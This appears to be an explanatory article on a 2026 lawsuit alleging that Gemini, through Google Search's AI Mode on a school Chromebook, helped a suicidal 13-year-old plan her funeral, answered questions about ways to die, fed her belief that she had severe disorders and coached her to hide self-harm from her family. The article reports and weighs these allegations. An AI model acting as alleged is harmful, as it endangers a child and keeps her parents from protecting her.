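# The November 2026 lawsuit over Gemini's conversations with a suicidal 13-year-old

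## The lawsuit, the girl's timeline and the Google product involved

In November 2026 the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Charlotte, North Carolina, sued Google over her conversations with Gemini, the company's family of AI models, on her school laptop. They allege that she discussed suicide with it for several months, and that its replies convinced her she had severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her funeral and coached her to hide her distress and self-harm from her family. The girl, whom the court papers call Emma, survived. No court has ruled on the allegations, and Google says it is reviewing them. Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide, or is afraid for someone else, can call or text 988 at any hour.

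The parents are suing as John and Jane Doe, according to the New York Times report that makes up most of Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026). The claims are Emma's, and her parents bring them because a 13-year-old ordinarily cannot conduct a lawsuit. They include defective design, negligence and a breach of California's new law on companion chatbots. The defendants are Google LLC and its parent company, Alphabet Inc., according to the summary of the complaint in Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026). Neither Emma's school nor the maker of the software that monitored its students' accounts is a defendant.

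Two law firms represent the family. The EdTech Law Center of Austin, Texas, exists to sue makers of educational technology, and Qureshi Law is a trial firm in Los Angeles. Much of the public detail comes from the press release in the EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026).

*Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026), an AFP report published by The New Indian Express, calls this the first known case to accuse Google of negligence over AI features on Chromebooks, the low-cost laptops that run Google's operating system. Many children use them. Google's operating system ran on 58% of the devices that manufacturers shipped to schools in 2025, compared with 22% for Microsoft's. These figures come from Futuresource Consulting, and Сизов (2026) repeats them from a Bloomberg report in *Штучний інтелект Google у американській школі спричинив кризу психічного здоров'я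 підлітка*.

### The complaint as evidence

Nearly everything the public knows about Emma's conversations comes from the complaint, the document the plaintiff's lawyers write to open a lawsuit. It sets out allegations that would, if true, entitle their client to a remedy. When they file it, no witness has testified and the defendant has not replied. If the defendant asks a judge to dismiss the case early, the judge generally assumes, for that decision only, that the factual allegations are true. A case can therefore survive a request to dismiss it without anyone having shown that the events happened as the complaint describes them.

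The lawyers say Emma was exchanging thousands of messages a month with Gemini by March 2026. Their press release quotes two of those messages, both written by Emma, and only paraphrases what Gemini wrote. The family has not released the full chat records, as Bot Mutiny points out, so outside readers cannot tell what came just before a quoted line or how often Gemini answered with a crisis referral, which directs a person at risk to a hotline, a trusted adult or emergency care.

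The quoted messages are more likely to be unrepresentative than fabricated. Google is best placed to check quotations against its own records, so inventing one for a court filing would be reckless. But lawyers pick the messages that best support their claim, and thirty alarming replies would be most of a record of forty but only a tiny share of a record of ten thousand.

The New York Times, Bloomberg and AFP all covered the case within days, but their accounts of that winter's events mostly describe the same complaint. Where they agree, they confirm only what the family alleges. The outlets independently added interviews with the lawyers, statements from Google and what they already knew about how schools manage Google's products.

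### AI Mode, AI Overviews and the Gemini app

The name "Gemini" in headlines about the case is correct but easy to misread, because Google uses it for both its AI models and one of the products that run on them.

The family alleges that Emma's conversations took place in AI Mode, a part of Google Search that works like a chatbot. Users can hold a multi-turn conversation with it, in which earlier messages affect later replies. AI Mode is distinct from the Gemini app, which is a stand-alone chatbot, and from AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries that appear above the ordinary results when a user searches.

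The difference mattered to schools because administrators could switch the Gemini app on or off for students in different grades, as they could with YouTube, but had no such switch for AI Mode or AI Overviews. They had complained about this, according to the New York Times report on Slashdot. Emma's school had blocked both the Gemini app and OpenAI's ChatGPT, The New Indian Express reports. Google Search remained available to her, including AI Mode, and the 13-year-old had long conversations with a chatbot even though the school had evidently decided to keep them off students' laptops.

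Her parents say they did not know she had access to Gemini. They allege that she could reach it only through the Chromebook she had to use for school. That would explain how they could miss months of heavy use, because there was no app on a phone to notice and the laptop was there for homework.

The lawyers also stress that Emma did not go looking for an AI. In their account, it first appeared in response to an ordinary search. This is plausible for an AI Overview, which appears without being requested, but a conversation in AI Mode continues only if the user keeps typing. So the lawyers may well be right about the first encounter, but the months that followed raise the question of whether a child in Emma's state was freely choosing to continue. The family alleges that she was not, and that she asked the AI itself how to stop.

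It is still unclear which ages and which kinds of school account Google admitted to AI Mode in December 2025. Emma was using her school account, one issued and administered by a school. The family alleges that Google turned on AI features by default for some students, but none of the EdTech Law Center, Bot Mutiny and The New Indian Express gives a minimum age for AI Mode or a rule for school accounts at that date. The answer could change the nature of the case. If Google had opened AI Mode to 13-year-olds on school accounts, Emma had access because of a product decision. If Google had meant to keep them out, something went wrong, perhaps a failed age check or a wrong age setting on her account, and Google might not be solely responsible.

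### From December 2025 to March 2026

Emma began using AI Mode heavily in December 2025. Her family says that before that winter she was a happy seventh grader with straight A's and no history of mental illness, and that she was a musician, a Girl Scout and a competitive racer.

Google released Gemini 3 Flash, the model the family blames, in the same month that Emma's heavy use began. The public accounts date both events only to the month, so it is unclear which came first. It is also unclear how soon the new model was answering students in AI Mode. A difference of a couple of weeks could matter because the lawsuit treats that particular model as the defective product.

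The lawyers say that the conversations became more frequent through January and February, and that Emma came to believe she had several major psychological disorders. On February 13, 2026, she started a Google Docs file titled "Funeral". By then she had been using AI Mode heavily for between six and eleven weeks. According to the complaint, she returned to the file over the following month with Gemini's help.

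By March the messages had grown to thousands a month, in sessions that ran late into the night and resumed when she woke. Even two thousand a month is more than sixty a day. The lawyers write of "exchanging" messages, so their count may include Gemini's replies, in which case Emma typed roughly half that number. Deccan Chronicle's *Google AI in School Triggered Teen’s Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, gives a looser figure of thousands of messages over the months she discussed suicidal thoughts with the AI.

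If the dates are right, the heavy use came first, followed by the girl's belief that she was ill and then the funeral document. That sequence alone cannot show that the heavy use caused the rest. A girl who was already becoming depressed in December might have turned to a chatbot for that reason, and the record would begin in much the same way. The family says she had no history of depression.

### March 17

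Emma's school used third-party monitoring software that scans students' school accounts and alerts staff to signs of danger. On March 17, 2026, it flagged the "Funeral" document and sent a crisis alert.

According to the EdTech Law Center, the alert went to a counselor who had left the school nine months earlier, because the software was misconfigured and still sent the counselor its alerts. The former counselor warned Emma's parents that their daughter was in imminent danger. Her mother, who was away from home that evening, logged into Emma's school account and saw her typing a suicide note in real time. Emma's father then intervened. Her parents took her straight to an emergency psychiatric evaluation, and she now has weekly therapy.

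Press accounts differ from the lawyers' on who alerted the parents. The New Indian Express and Сизов report that the school notified them, and The New York Times reports that the school sent them a message. In the lawyers' version, someone who used to work at the school passed on an alert from the school's software. That version is the better one to follow because it is more specific and the lawyers drafted the complaint. The two versions may not be far apart, since a short news story could easily attribute such an alert to "the school".

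If the lawyers are right, the counselor left the school in about June 2025, nine months before March 2026 and well before Emma's heavy use of AI Mode began. In that case, the warning got through partly by luck, because it depended on someone with no remaining duty to the school reading the alert and acting on it. It is not clear whether any current staff member received the same alert. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the complaint states that the alert allowed school staff to intervene, which suggests that someone at the school may have been involved too.

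The software flagged a document 32 days after Emma started it. No public account reports that it flagged her conversations in AI Mode, which had gone on for much longer, or explains why the alert came on March 17 rather than in February. Emma may have added something that day that matched the program's warning signs, or earlier alerts may have been lost. The school or its supplier presumably configured the software, and Google could be expected to say so.

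The family, however, argues that an outside program detected the danger that evening from a single file, while Google had both the file and the conversations and warned nobody. The complaint states, "At no time did Google's products issue an alert of any ..."

### The filing, the move to federal court and the present state of the case

Sources disagree about when the family filed the lawsuit. The New York Times and AFP reported that they filed on Monday, November 2, 2026. Bot Mutiny gives the same date and lists the case as number 26CV507724 in the Superior Court of Santa Clara County, California. The EdTech Law Center gives November 4, and its press release of that day describes the suit as filed "today".

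A third report, from the legal news service Law360, probably explains the gap. *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* says the case moved to federal court in California on Wednesday, which was November 4. This step is called removal, in which a defendant transfers a case that the plaintiff filed in state court to the federal court for the same area. The copy of the complaint on the website of the family's lawyers is consistent with this, because its file name includes the date November 4 and the label "Dkt-001-1". Federal courts number documents in that style, and a state complaint that arrives with a notice of removal would normally be an attachment to the first entry on the docket, the court's list of filings in the case.

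Most likely, the family filed in state court on November 2, and on November 4 the defendants removed the case to federal court and the lawyers announced the lawsuit. The filing date is fairly certain. The evidence for the removal comes from Law360 and the file name, but news stories published two days later still described a case in state court.

Removal does not decide the merits, and it may not be final. Defendants often justify it on the ground that the two sides come from different states, as a North Carolina family and a California company do. Federal law restricts that ground when a company is sued in its home state, and courts have disagreed about whether a defendant can avoid the restriction by removing the case before it is formally served. Google and Alphabet have their headquarters in Santa Clara County, so if they relied on that ground, the family has an argument for returning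 the case to state court.

By early December 2026, there was no public sign of a ruling on that point or on the allegations. Google had not replied publicly beyond its statements to the press, though it had announced new AI settings for schools in the week of the filing.

On December 1, 2026, parents from eight states filed a separate lawsuit against Google over AI in schools, the Associated Press reported in Education Week's *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026). They want a court to order Google to "eliminate" Gemini from its education products. Emma's case concerns an injury to one child, and a decision in either lawsuit would not settle the other.

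## What the complaint says Gemini did in the conversations

Neither the EdTech Law Center's press release nor the New York Times report on Slashdot quotes a reply from Gemini, so readers have only the lawyers' and reporters' descriptions of Gemini as having "coached" or "helped" Emma. "Coached" could fairly describe step-by-step instructions, but a lawyer might also use it for a vague answer to a question that called for an entirely different response.

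The alleged failures also differ in how much of the record a reader would need to judge them. A reader could judge a reply that teaches a 13-year-old to deceive her parents about self-harm without seeing any others. Telling whether a girl was slowly coming to believe she was gravely ill would take much more of the record, because if Gemini produced that belief, it may have done so over hundreds of replies that each look harmless.

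### Guidance for people a suicidal child confides in

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, the US national hotline, teaches five steps to anyone worried about another person: ask directly about suicide, be there, help keep the person safe, help them connect with support, and follow up. It also warns helpers not to promise the person secrecy. Researchers have tested whether asking about suicide plants the idea, as many people fear, and have not found that it does.

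Clinics ask about suicide more formally. The National Institute of Mental Health publishes a questionnaire for young patients called Ask Suicide-Screening Questions. It has four yes-or-no questions, and if a patient answers yes to any of them, staff ask a fifth, whether they are having thoughts of killing themselves right now. If the answer is yes again, staff keep the patient in sight and arrange a full evaluation at once. For a child who can go home, clinicians often write a safety plan with her. It lists her warning signs, what helps her cope, whom she can turn to, and how the adults at home will make it safer. Her parents have to know about the danger for the plan to work, so clinicians tell young patients that confidentiality has limits when a life is at risk.

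There is also "safe-messaging" guidance, which covers how to talk about suicide in public. The World Health Organization advises journalists to leave out methods, avoid presenting suicide as a solution to problems, and tell readers where to find help. It wrote that advice for mass audiences, but the case for following it is even stronger when talking to one child who has just mentioned wanting to die.

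These bodies wrote their guidance for people to follow, and a chatbot cannot sit with a child until her mother comes home. It is also unclear how closely chatbot makers follow it. In KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*, Guadalupe Hayes-Mota, who directs the bioethics program at Santa Clara University, asks for proof that developers use clinically validated guidelines.

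Still, much of the guidance applies to a text conversation. A good reply would ask plainly about suicide, withhold information about methods, urge the child to tell a nearby adult, and give her a hotline. Later replies would stay consistent with this. Nothing in the guidance requires a helper to go silent, since a bare refusal could leave a frightened child alone. So continuing to talk to Emma was not a failure in itself, and Gemini's replies should be judged by their content.

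### Questions about ways to die

Public accounts differ in how strongly they state this allegation. The EdTech Law Center's press release says Emma "sought information" from Gemini about several ways of ending her life, but does not describe Gemini's answers. Bot Mutiny's summary of the complaint says Gemini supplied information when she asked. *Lawsuit Claims Student's Google AI Use Turned Into 'Life-Threatening Obsession'* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes the strongest wording, from the complaint itself, which says Gemini "had coached Emma" on suicide and on planning her funeral. Bloomberg's report in Deccan Chronicle says many messages "detailed" methods, but does not specify whether Emma or Gemini supplied the detail.

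The lawyers clearly mean to allege more than that a child asked terrible questions, but the only specifics they chose to publicize are from Emma's side of the exchange. Gemini might have refused and given her a hotline number, offered a general safety warning, which can contain a fact that a suicidal reader could misuse, or given her usable instructions. The family's case is far stronger if the record contains such instructions, and a single reply containing them would show a serious failure if Emma had already disclosed that she was suicidal.

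So the messages just before each question matter a great deal. A question about a danger can look like an ordinary search query if it comes out of the blue and is worded as curiosity. But a system that can read the whole conversation has no good reason to treat the question as research when the person asking has just written about wanting to die.

At least one of Emma's questions concerned an upcoming family trip, according to the press release. Clinicians ask whether a suicidal person has a plan, and they treat a specific time and place as a sign of greater urgency. If Emma mentioned the trip in her message, Gemini received a message that included that sign.

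The record might also show how many attempts she made. Google told AFP that AI Mode has protections against self-harm and against attempts to get around them, so its lawyers may argue that she reworded her questions until one got through. That might explain a harmful reply, but it would be a weak excuse for it. A child who keeps asking after several refusals is giving more evidence that she is in danger, and a counselor would grow more worried each time she asked.

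### Hiding distress and self-harm

The family alleges that Gemini coached Emma to hide her despair and self-harm from her parents, siblings and friends. Of the allegations about what Gemini wrote, this one has the least public detail. The press release does not quote these exchanges or indicate whether Emma asked for such advice or Gemini gave it unprompted.

凤凰网's *谷歌遭家长起诉* (2026), a Chinese report that credits Reuters, gives a milder version, in which Gemini helped her conceal her state of mind. Helping a teenager hide a low mood is bad in these circumstances, but helping her hide self-harm from her parents is much worse, because it can prevent them from getting her treatment and making the home safer.

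If the lawyers' version is accurate, a single reply would prove it, and it would be hard to find a context that excused that reply. The strongest excuse would be that the child had good reason to fear a parent, because telling that parent might put her in more danger. In that case, a counselor would look for another adult she trusted. But the lawyers describe Emma's family as close and supportive, and the alleged advice also covered siblings and friends, which would have left very few people to notice.

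Such a reply can also have a more ordinary explanation. Teenagers want privacy for many reasons, and most of their questions about it are harmless. But an answer that suits nearly all of them becomes dangerous for a girl who mentioned self-harm an hour earlier. If Gemini's replies were of that kind, it failed by ignoring what Emma had already written. If she named self-harm in the question itself, the reply was wrong even without that context.

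This allegation also affects how much a crisis referral could have helped. The usual advice to a child is to tell a trusted adult, and a chatbot that gives that advice and then helps her keep her secret undoes its own referral.

### The "Funeral" document

Emma told Gemini, "I am planning my own funeral," according to the complaint as reported by The New York Times. The EdTech Law Center alleges that Gemini advised her on composing a eulogy and suggested quotations and songs to include.

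A 13-year-old seldom has an ordinary reason to plan her own funeral, although many healthy adults plan theirs and people often need help with a eulogy. The Columbia scale, a questionnaire that many hospitals and schools use to assess suicide risk, counts writing a suicide note and giving away valuables as preparation for suicide. Planning one's own funeral is close enough to those acts that an adult who heard about it from a seventh grader should stop discussing music and ask her whether she was thinking of killing herself.

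If Gemini replied to that sentence with a list of songs, that reply alone would be damning. But the public accounts do not give the order of the messages. Emma may have asked for songs first and explained later whose funeral it was, in which case Gemini might be at fault only for the later replies. She may also have used separate conversations. A chatbot generally works from the messages in the current conversation, plus whatever the product stores about the user, so a request for help with a eulogy in a new conversation could have looked like it came from a grieving granddaughter.

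That explanation gets weaker as the weeks go on, because Emma would have had to never mention the funeral's purpose when asking Gemini for help with it during the month she allegedly kept returning to the document. The sentence quoted by The New York Times shows that she disclosed the purpose at least once.

The phrase "with Gemini's help" is vague. The file was in Google Docs, but the family says the conversations took place in AI Mode, so Emma could have copied suggestions into the file by hand. Neither the EdTech Law Center nor Bot Mutiny reports that Gemini could read the file. Without access, it would have had only what she typed into the chat, not the file's title or contents.

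A subheading in Punjabi Jagran's *13 ਸਾਲਾ ਬੱਚੀ ਨੇ Gemini AI ਤੋਂ ਮੰਗੀ ਮਦਦ* (2026) says the chatbot helped write the suicide note, but the lawyers' press release does not claim this. The release describes help with a eulogy, and separately describes Emma's mother watching her daughter compose a note. The closest detail in the New York Times report is Emma's search for "what is a suicide note". A student could ask that about a novel, though it looks very different beside her other messages. Punjabi Jagran also opens its article by describing a different lawsuit, about a 17-year-old boy, so it is an unreliable source for the details of this one.

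### The belief that she had several severe disorders

The EdTech Law Center's page about the case alleges that Gemini "diagnosed" Emma with several severe disorders. The center's press release says instead that she became convinced she had them as the chats grew more frequent. The New York Times describes her as becoming convinced "following interactions with AI Mode". The last two descriptions would be true even if Gemini had never named a disorder.

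She could have come to the belief in several ways. Gemini might have told her outright that she had a particular condition, which would show in a single reply. It might have listed the symptoms of a condition and left her to recognize herself in them. Or she might have suggested one diagnosis after another, with Gemini agreeing each time. Each agreement might look mild on its own, and a reader would need the whole sequence to see that Gemini had never challenged her.

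One of Emma's messages gives a little evidence about this. She wrote that she had felt happy three months earlier, then continued, "appareantly i am probably severely depressed but no one knows". She added that she would probably "fit the criteria for inpatient at psych ward". The word "apparently" suggests that she was repeating a conclusion she had heard or read, and few seventh graders talk about criteria for inpatient care unless they have picked the phrase up somewhere. Gemini is an obvious possible source, but so are websites, videos and other teenagers.

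The message also contains most of what a helper would need to know. Emma gave her approximate age, reported a sharp change over three months, described herself as severely ill, and said that nobody knew. If her troubles began in December, as the lawyers say, she probably wrote it around March. An adult following the guidance would have immediately asked her about suicide, then whom she could tell that day. The press release does not include Gemini's answer, which would show more about how the system treated her than any of the lawyers' descriptions.

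A chatbot can recite the criteria for diagnosing depression but lacks the means to apply them. American psychiatrists diagnose major depression when a patient has had at least five of nine listed symptoms during the same two weeks, the symptoms are a change from how she was before, and they cause real distress or impairment. Psychiatrists also have to rule out other explanations, such as a medical illness. Gemini had only what Emma typed, and could not observe her, speak to her parents or send her for a blood test.

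One set of symptoms could lead to several diagnoses, because poor sleep, trouble concentrating and irritability appear in the descriptions of many disorders. A worried child who checks herself against one list after another will match several, and each match will feel like new evidence even though the symptoms are the same. A teenager who stays up late with a laptop, as Emma allegedly did, will also sleep badly and find it hard to concentrate, whatever else is wrong. A clinician would consider that before diagnosing anything, and Gemini might have too if it had been told about the late nights or had asked.

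None of this means that a chatbot should refuse to discuss depression with teenagers. Emma was in serious trouble, and it would have been good advice to tell her that her symptoms sounded like depression and that she should see a doctor soon. The harm would come from replies that called her condition depression without advising her to see a doctor, or that presented it as permanent. The press release alleges that she came to see suicide as "her only way out", which is a far more dangerous belief than a mistaken diagnosis, but it does not allege that Gemini told her this. The lawyers would have had good reason to publicize such a reply, so its absence is weak evidence that they do not have one.

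Emma first used the AI features for schoolwork in the autumn of 2025, according to Yildirim. As she used them more, 凤凰网 reports, she began to confide in Gemini about family relationships, stress and self-harm. The early conversations would help to settle whether Emma or Gemini first mentioned a disorder. If Gemini did, the lawyers' word "diagnosed" starts to look fair; otherwise, the charge is that Gemini failed to correct her.

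### Asking how to stop

At some point Emma typed, "how do i stop my addiction of asking ai random questions". The lawyers describe her as pleading, but her tone is hard to judge. She used a serious word, "addiction", and then called the conversations "yapping", which is how a 13-year-old might joke about talking too much. She could have been both joking and serious, since children often joke about things that frighten them. The surrounding messages and the time of night would probably make her tone clear, but the press release gives neither.

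It also leaves out what Gemini wrote back. The reply may have been sensible, such as suggesting that Emma put the laptop in another room at night, tell a parent, or find something else to do after school. She might then have typed another question a minute later and received another answer. In that case the fault, if there was one, would be in a product that gave her advice about stopping and then carried on as though she had never asked, rather than in any single reply.

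Guidance on suicide does not address this directly, because the people who wrote it were not thinking of a helper that is always available and never gets tired. California's law on companion chatbots comes closer. It requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours during a continuing interaction, to take a break. The law may or may not cover AI Mode, but even a modest measure like this would have given Emma an interruption without her having to ask for it.

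A hard cutoff could have made her more isolated if no person took Gemini's place. By her own account no one else knew how ill she felt, so for a time Gemini may have been the only place where she talked about it. That is why the guidance puts so much weight on connecting a child with someone else. Her request for help with stopping was a good opportunity to do this, because she was already looking for a way to end the conversations.

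### Whether Gemini ever referred her to real help

The coverage does not establish that Gemini never pointed Emma toward help. 凤凰网 comes closest to saying so, describing the complaint as alleging that Gemini failed to guide her "及时" ("in time" or "promptly") to sources of help in the real world. That could mean Gemini gave no referral or gave one too late. The description is also a Chinese paraphrase of an English document, so it is weak evidence of the complaint's exact wording.

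The lawyers' case page says that Google's chatbot did all this without "a single alert to school personnel or her parents", and the complaint is equally categorical. Those statements concern warnings to other people, not what Gemini told Emma herself, and the press release has no matching sentence about hotlines. If months of messages about suicide had produced no crisis referral of any sort, that would be one of the most powerful facts in the case and would probably appear in the first paragraph of the announcement. Press releases are short and lawyers do hold things back, so the omission proves little, but it makes it somewhat less likely that Gemini never referred Emma to crisis help.

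That leaves the possibility that no referral appeared, and two ways in which Emma could have seen referrals and still come to harm.

The worst finding for Google would be that AI Mode never made a referral. That would mean it missed every sign over several months, including statements as direct as the one about her own funeral. This could happen if her phrasing never triggered the safeguards, or if they did not work on her account.

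Emma might have seen a hotline number, ignored it, and typed her next message. Google describes something similar in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, about an earlier claim over a man who used Gemini. The company says the chatbot had told him it was an AI and had referred him to help. Under the guidance, showing a number only weakly meets one step, helping the person connect. A better reply would ask Emma whether an adult was in the house, and the next would ask whether she had spoken to them. But if Gemini's later replies were careful, continuing the conversation would not count against it.

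Gemini might have given the hotline and ideas for the eulogy in consecutive sentences, or shown her a referral one day and helped her hide her distress the next. A child could reasonably conclude from this that the hotline was a formality.

Andrew Liddell, one of the family's lawyers, told AFP that Emma "was able to keep going back over and over and over again". He may have meant that she returned after something turned her away, or only that she used AI Mode every day and nothing ever stopped her. In The New Indian Express's copy of the AFP report, he also called Google's safeguards "obviously insufficient", which could mean that protections appeared and failed or that none ever appeared.

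If both sides' public statements are broadly accurate, the most likely of the three possibilities is that Gemini made referrals but also gave harmful replies. Google says that AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm, and even a mediocre safeguard should have produced an occasional referral over thousands of messages, many of them about suicide. That is compatible with the family's claim that Gemini also wrote things no safeguard should have let through. If the harmful replies turn out to be milder than the lawyers suggest, it will be more accurate to say that Gemini made referrals and kept talking. A record with no referrals would be moderately surprising.

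How well Gemini did depends on when the referrals came and what the next reply contained, as well as how many there were. A referral in December, before Emma had mentioned suicide, would be less useful than one on the night she asked about the family trip. If AI Mode displayed the hotline in a box beside the reply, a text-only transcript might omit it, and the family's lawyers could in good faith have missed referrals that were on Emma's screen.

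### No alert to her parents or her school

The complaint alleges that Google's products issued no alert "of any kind." This is the clearest of the seven allegations, and Google's comment to AFP does not contradict it. According to Punjabi Jagran, the complaint also alleges that the school's monitoring software caught only the document, not the AI chats.

The family also complains about access to transcripts. According to the EdTech Law Center, Google lets holders of personal accounts see complete transcripts of their conversations with its AI but allegedly suppresses them for student accounts. If so, a parent who became worried in January and logged in to the school account might have found the "Funeral" file from mid-February onward, but never the conversations behind it. Unlike an alert, a readable history helps only parents who are already suspicious.

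A school counselor who learned that a 13-year-old was planning her own funeral would have to tell the girl's parents, or another responsible adult if the parents were the danger. Software makers have not traditionally taken on that duty, and search engines do not usually notify a family about what a child looks up. But alerting parents was technically possible by the time Emma's heavy use began. Three months earlier, in September 2025, OpenAI had begun offering parents alerts about signs of acute distress on linked teenage accounts.

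Some alerts would be false, and a school that receives too many will stop reading them. Some children would stop confiding in a chatbot if they knew it might report them, which would be a loss if it was giving them good advice. On a school account, the warning would probably go to school staff first, and the only warning sent in this case went to a counselor who no longer worked at the school.

The question of alerts is also tied to referrals. If Gemini never showed Emma a hotline, Google's systems may have failed to recognize that she was in danger, and so could not have warned anyone. If it showed her the hotline repeatedly, the systems had detected the danger, probably many times, on an account that belonged to a school. Proof of frequent referrals would help Google answer the charge that Gemini ignored her, but make it harder to explain why no adult heard about the danger.

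## Google's response and the safeguards it describes

Google spokesperson Jose Castaneda told AFP that the company was reviewing the family's claims and took the matter "very seriously", according to an AFP report carried by The New Indian Express on November 6, 2026. AFP also paraphrased Google as saying that AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to bypass them. By early December, Google had said nothing more publicly about Emma, and no court filing from Google answering the allegations had surfaced.

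In its reply, Google neither admits nor denies anything. It is too early to read much into that, because a defendant usually has three or four weeks after service to respond to a complaint, depending on the court, and the two sides often agree to extend the deadline. In the Gavalas case, however, Google said its chatbot had referred the user to help, and it has not said that about Emma. Its lawyers may not have finished reading thousands of messages, or they may be wary of discussing a child's school account in public. Still, Google could easily mention a long record of crisis referrals, so its silence is weak evidence that no such record exists.

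The claim about safeguards is also hard to apply to Emma's case. AFP reported it in the present tense in November, but the family says the product harmed her between December and March, and Google may have changed the protections since. "Safeguards" could mean training the model to decline certain requests, a separate program that screens messages, or a box with a hotline number. Google has not specified which of these AI Mode had that winter, or whether they worked differently for children.

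In July 2026, four months before the lawsuit, Google spokesman Davis Thomson made a more general statement about young users. He told Education Week that "our AI tools provide extra layers of protection" on top of the guardrails in Search, and that "parents have controls to turn Search off". He was responding to outside tests whose results Google disputes. PBS News received the same statement, and neither outlet quotes Google on what the extra layers are.

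The part about parents fits Emma's situation badly. Google's parental controls, Family Link, are for a child's personal account, but Emma's school managed hers. Her parents could have asked the school to block Search, but they would have had to know that it contained a chatbot. eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* lists the documented Family Link settings for Search, and even on a personal account, none of them removes AI Mode while keeping ordinary results.

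### Protections documented for school accounts

Google's help page for school administrators, *Control access to Google services by age*, is the best guide to what Emma's account should have allowed, though it is undated and its rules may have been different that winter. Under those rules, Google treats everyone at a primary or secondary school as under 18 unless the school identifies them as an adult. On personal accounts, by contrast, Google has also estimated users' ages from their activity since 2025. Google's systems would have treated Emma as an adult only if someone had labeled her account that way, directly or as part of a group, or had registered the school as the wrong type of institution. Either mistake is possible, but is less likely to explain her access to AI Mode than it first appears.

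The page has three rules about Search for students under 18. SafeSearch, a filter aimed mainly at explicit content such as pornography, is on by default. Students cannot use Search Labs, where Google tries out new features. They can see AI Overviews in some countries. The page does not mention AI Mode.

The help page contains a general rule that students under 18 cannot use a Google service that lacks its own on/off switch. AI Mode had no such switch, so the rule would have kept Emma out if Google had counted AI Mode as a separate service. Google more likely treated it as part of Search. *Google Search*, a July 2026 risk assessment by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, describes a single Search experience for everyone under 18, with no age limit specific to AI, in which a feature at the bottom of each AI Overview leads directly into AI Mode. Although the assessment came four months after Emma's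 crisis, it and the help page make a product decision by Google the most likely reason that a 13-year-old could use AI Mode at school.

For years, Google Search has displayed a crisis hotline above the results of many searches about suicide. The help page does not cover this panel, so it does not establish whether students also see it in AI Mode. A trigger designed for single searches might detect a question such as "what is a suicide note" but miss a message that is alarming only because of earlier messages.

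Google documents far more safeguards for the Gemini app than for AI Mode. Its 2025 post *How we're working to keep students safe in the AI age* describes content policies suited to young people and a version of the app built for teenagers. PhoneArena's *Google's latest AI rollout targets students and teachers in surprising ways* reports stronger content filters for users under 18 in Google's AI tools for schools. AI Mode may follow the same policies, since it also runs on Gemini, but neither source states that it does. By blocking the app, Emma's school may have removed access to the Google chatbot with the best-documented protections for teenagers while leaving AI Mode, which has almost none documented, available.

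School administrators can search students' conversations in the Gemini app, according to PhoneArena. Google says in its June 2026 guide to new school features that administrators can also use an archive called Google Vault to retrieve "temporary" chats, which do not appear in the student's own history. Google describes no equivalent for AI Mode in that guide.

In November 2026, eight months after Emma's crisis, Google began introducing a setting for Search called Search Services History. Google's *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users* explains that the setting saves a student's searches and the AI's responses to the student's account. Students can view the history, delete it or turn it off. Administrators can stop Google from saving it for Search only by turning off the Search service itself, and the page describes no way for administrators or parents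 to read it.

Google also notes there that its older history setting, Web & App Activity, is not available to school users under 18. This is consistent with the family's allegation that student accounts could not show full transcripts, but does not prove it. Google could still have kept a copy, because a company can log conversations without displaying them to the user.

Parental consent is another safeguard, but it does little in practice. In its guide to AI in education, Google says that administrators can switch on services outside its core school package with parental consent, and it treats Search as one of these "other" services. Emma's parents may have signed a form allowing Google services without being told that Search now included a chatbot. If so, Google could point to the school's duty to obtain consent, and the family could reply that consent to a search engine in September does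 not cover features Google adds by December. No public account describes what, if anything, they signed.

### The family's reply

Andrew Liddell responded to Google that whatever safeguards it had put in place were "obviously insufficient", which he infers from the result. If the conversations went as the complaint describes, he is right, since no adequate safeguard would let a chatbot help a child plan her own funeral over several weeks. But he does not identify which protection failed.

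He also told AFP that schools should keep Search off until Google removes AI Mode from it or "ensures that every single student is always safe" when using AI. No product or school counselor could meet the second condition. The first is realistic because Google decides what appears in students' search results. Most of the argument over Google's school settings since August has been about that demand or a similar one.

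### Gemini in Google Classroom from August 2026

In its 2025 post, Google told schools that features like Gemini were off by default for teenage students until an administrator turned them on. In August 2026, it switched Gemini on by default for many students in kindergarten through twelfth grade.

The change affected Google Classroom, the company's platform for assigning and collecting schoolwork. Robbie Torney, who heads AI assessments at Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, writes in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* that Gemini in Classroom had previously been on by default only for students aged 18 and over. Younger students now got a "Gemini" tab, he writes, where they could ask for help with schoolwork and generate quizzes, study guides and images. Google did not ask schools first, and several administrators told The New York Times that they learned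 of the change only afterwards. Google had announced a similar default in 2025 but did not carry it out.

The August change cannot have contributed to Emma's conversations because it came five months after her crisis and involved a different product. It also applied only to schools that had already given students the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook, a related study tool, and Emma's school had blocked the app. The change does show that Google was willing to turn on AI for minors and leave administrators to notice, which resembles what the family alleges about Search. But adding a tab at schools that had already accepted Gemini is a smaller step than giving a chatbot to students whose school had rejected one.

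### The November policy on Search

Google reversed the August default on November 3, 2026. Chris Phillips, its vice president and general manager of education, announced the new rules in *Designing responsible AI for learning*. Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search will be off for K-12 student accounts until "school administrators explicitly turn them on," according to ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026), which carries the Associated Press report. A school that refuses AI in Search will also lose Google Search.

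Reports differ on whether this covers AI Mode. AFP wrote that the AI tools inside Search were "notably not among" those Google would disable by default, and AI Mode is not one of the four products that Phillips named. But Search is, and a student whose account cannot open Search cannot open AI Mode within it, so both will be off by default. AFP's point matters once a school turns Search back on, because the AI tools return with it.

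Schools may still have some choice about the kind of AI. *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?* (Ross, 2026) describes two reported options. One is Search with AI Overviews and open-ended chat. The other replaces the chat with Guided Learning, a tutoring feature that prompts students with questions instead of giving them the answer. Ross, who has promoted educational technology since 1994, advises schools to confirm these options before planning around them. Radar Digital's *Google will block Search in schools that refuse AI* (2026) also reports two modes, both of which include AI.

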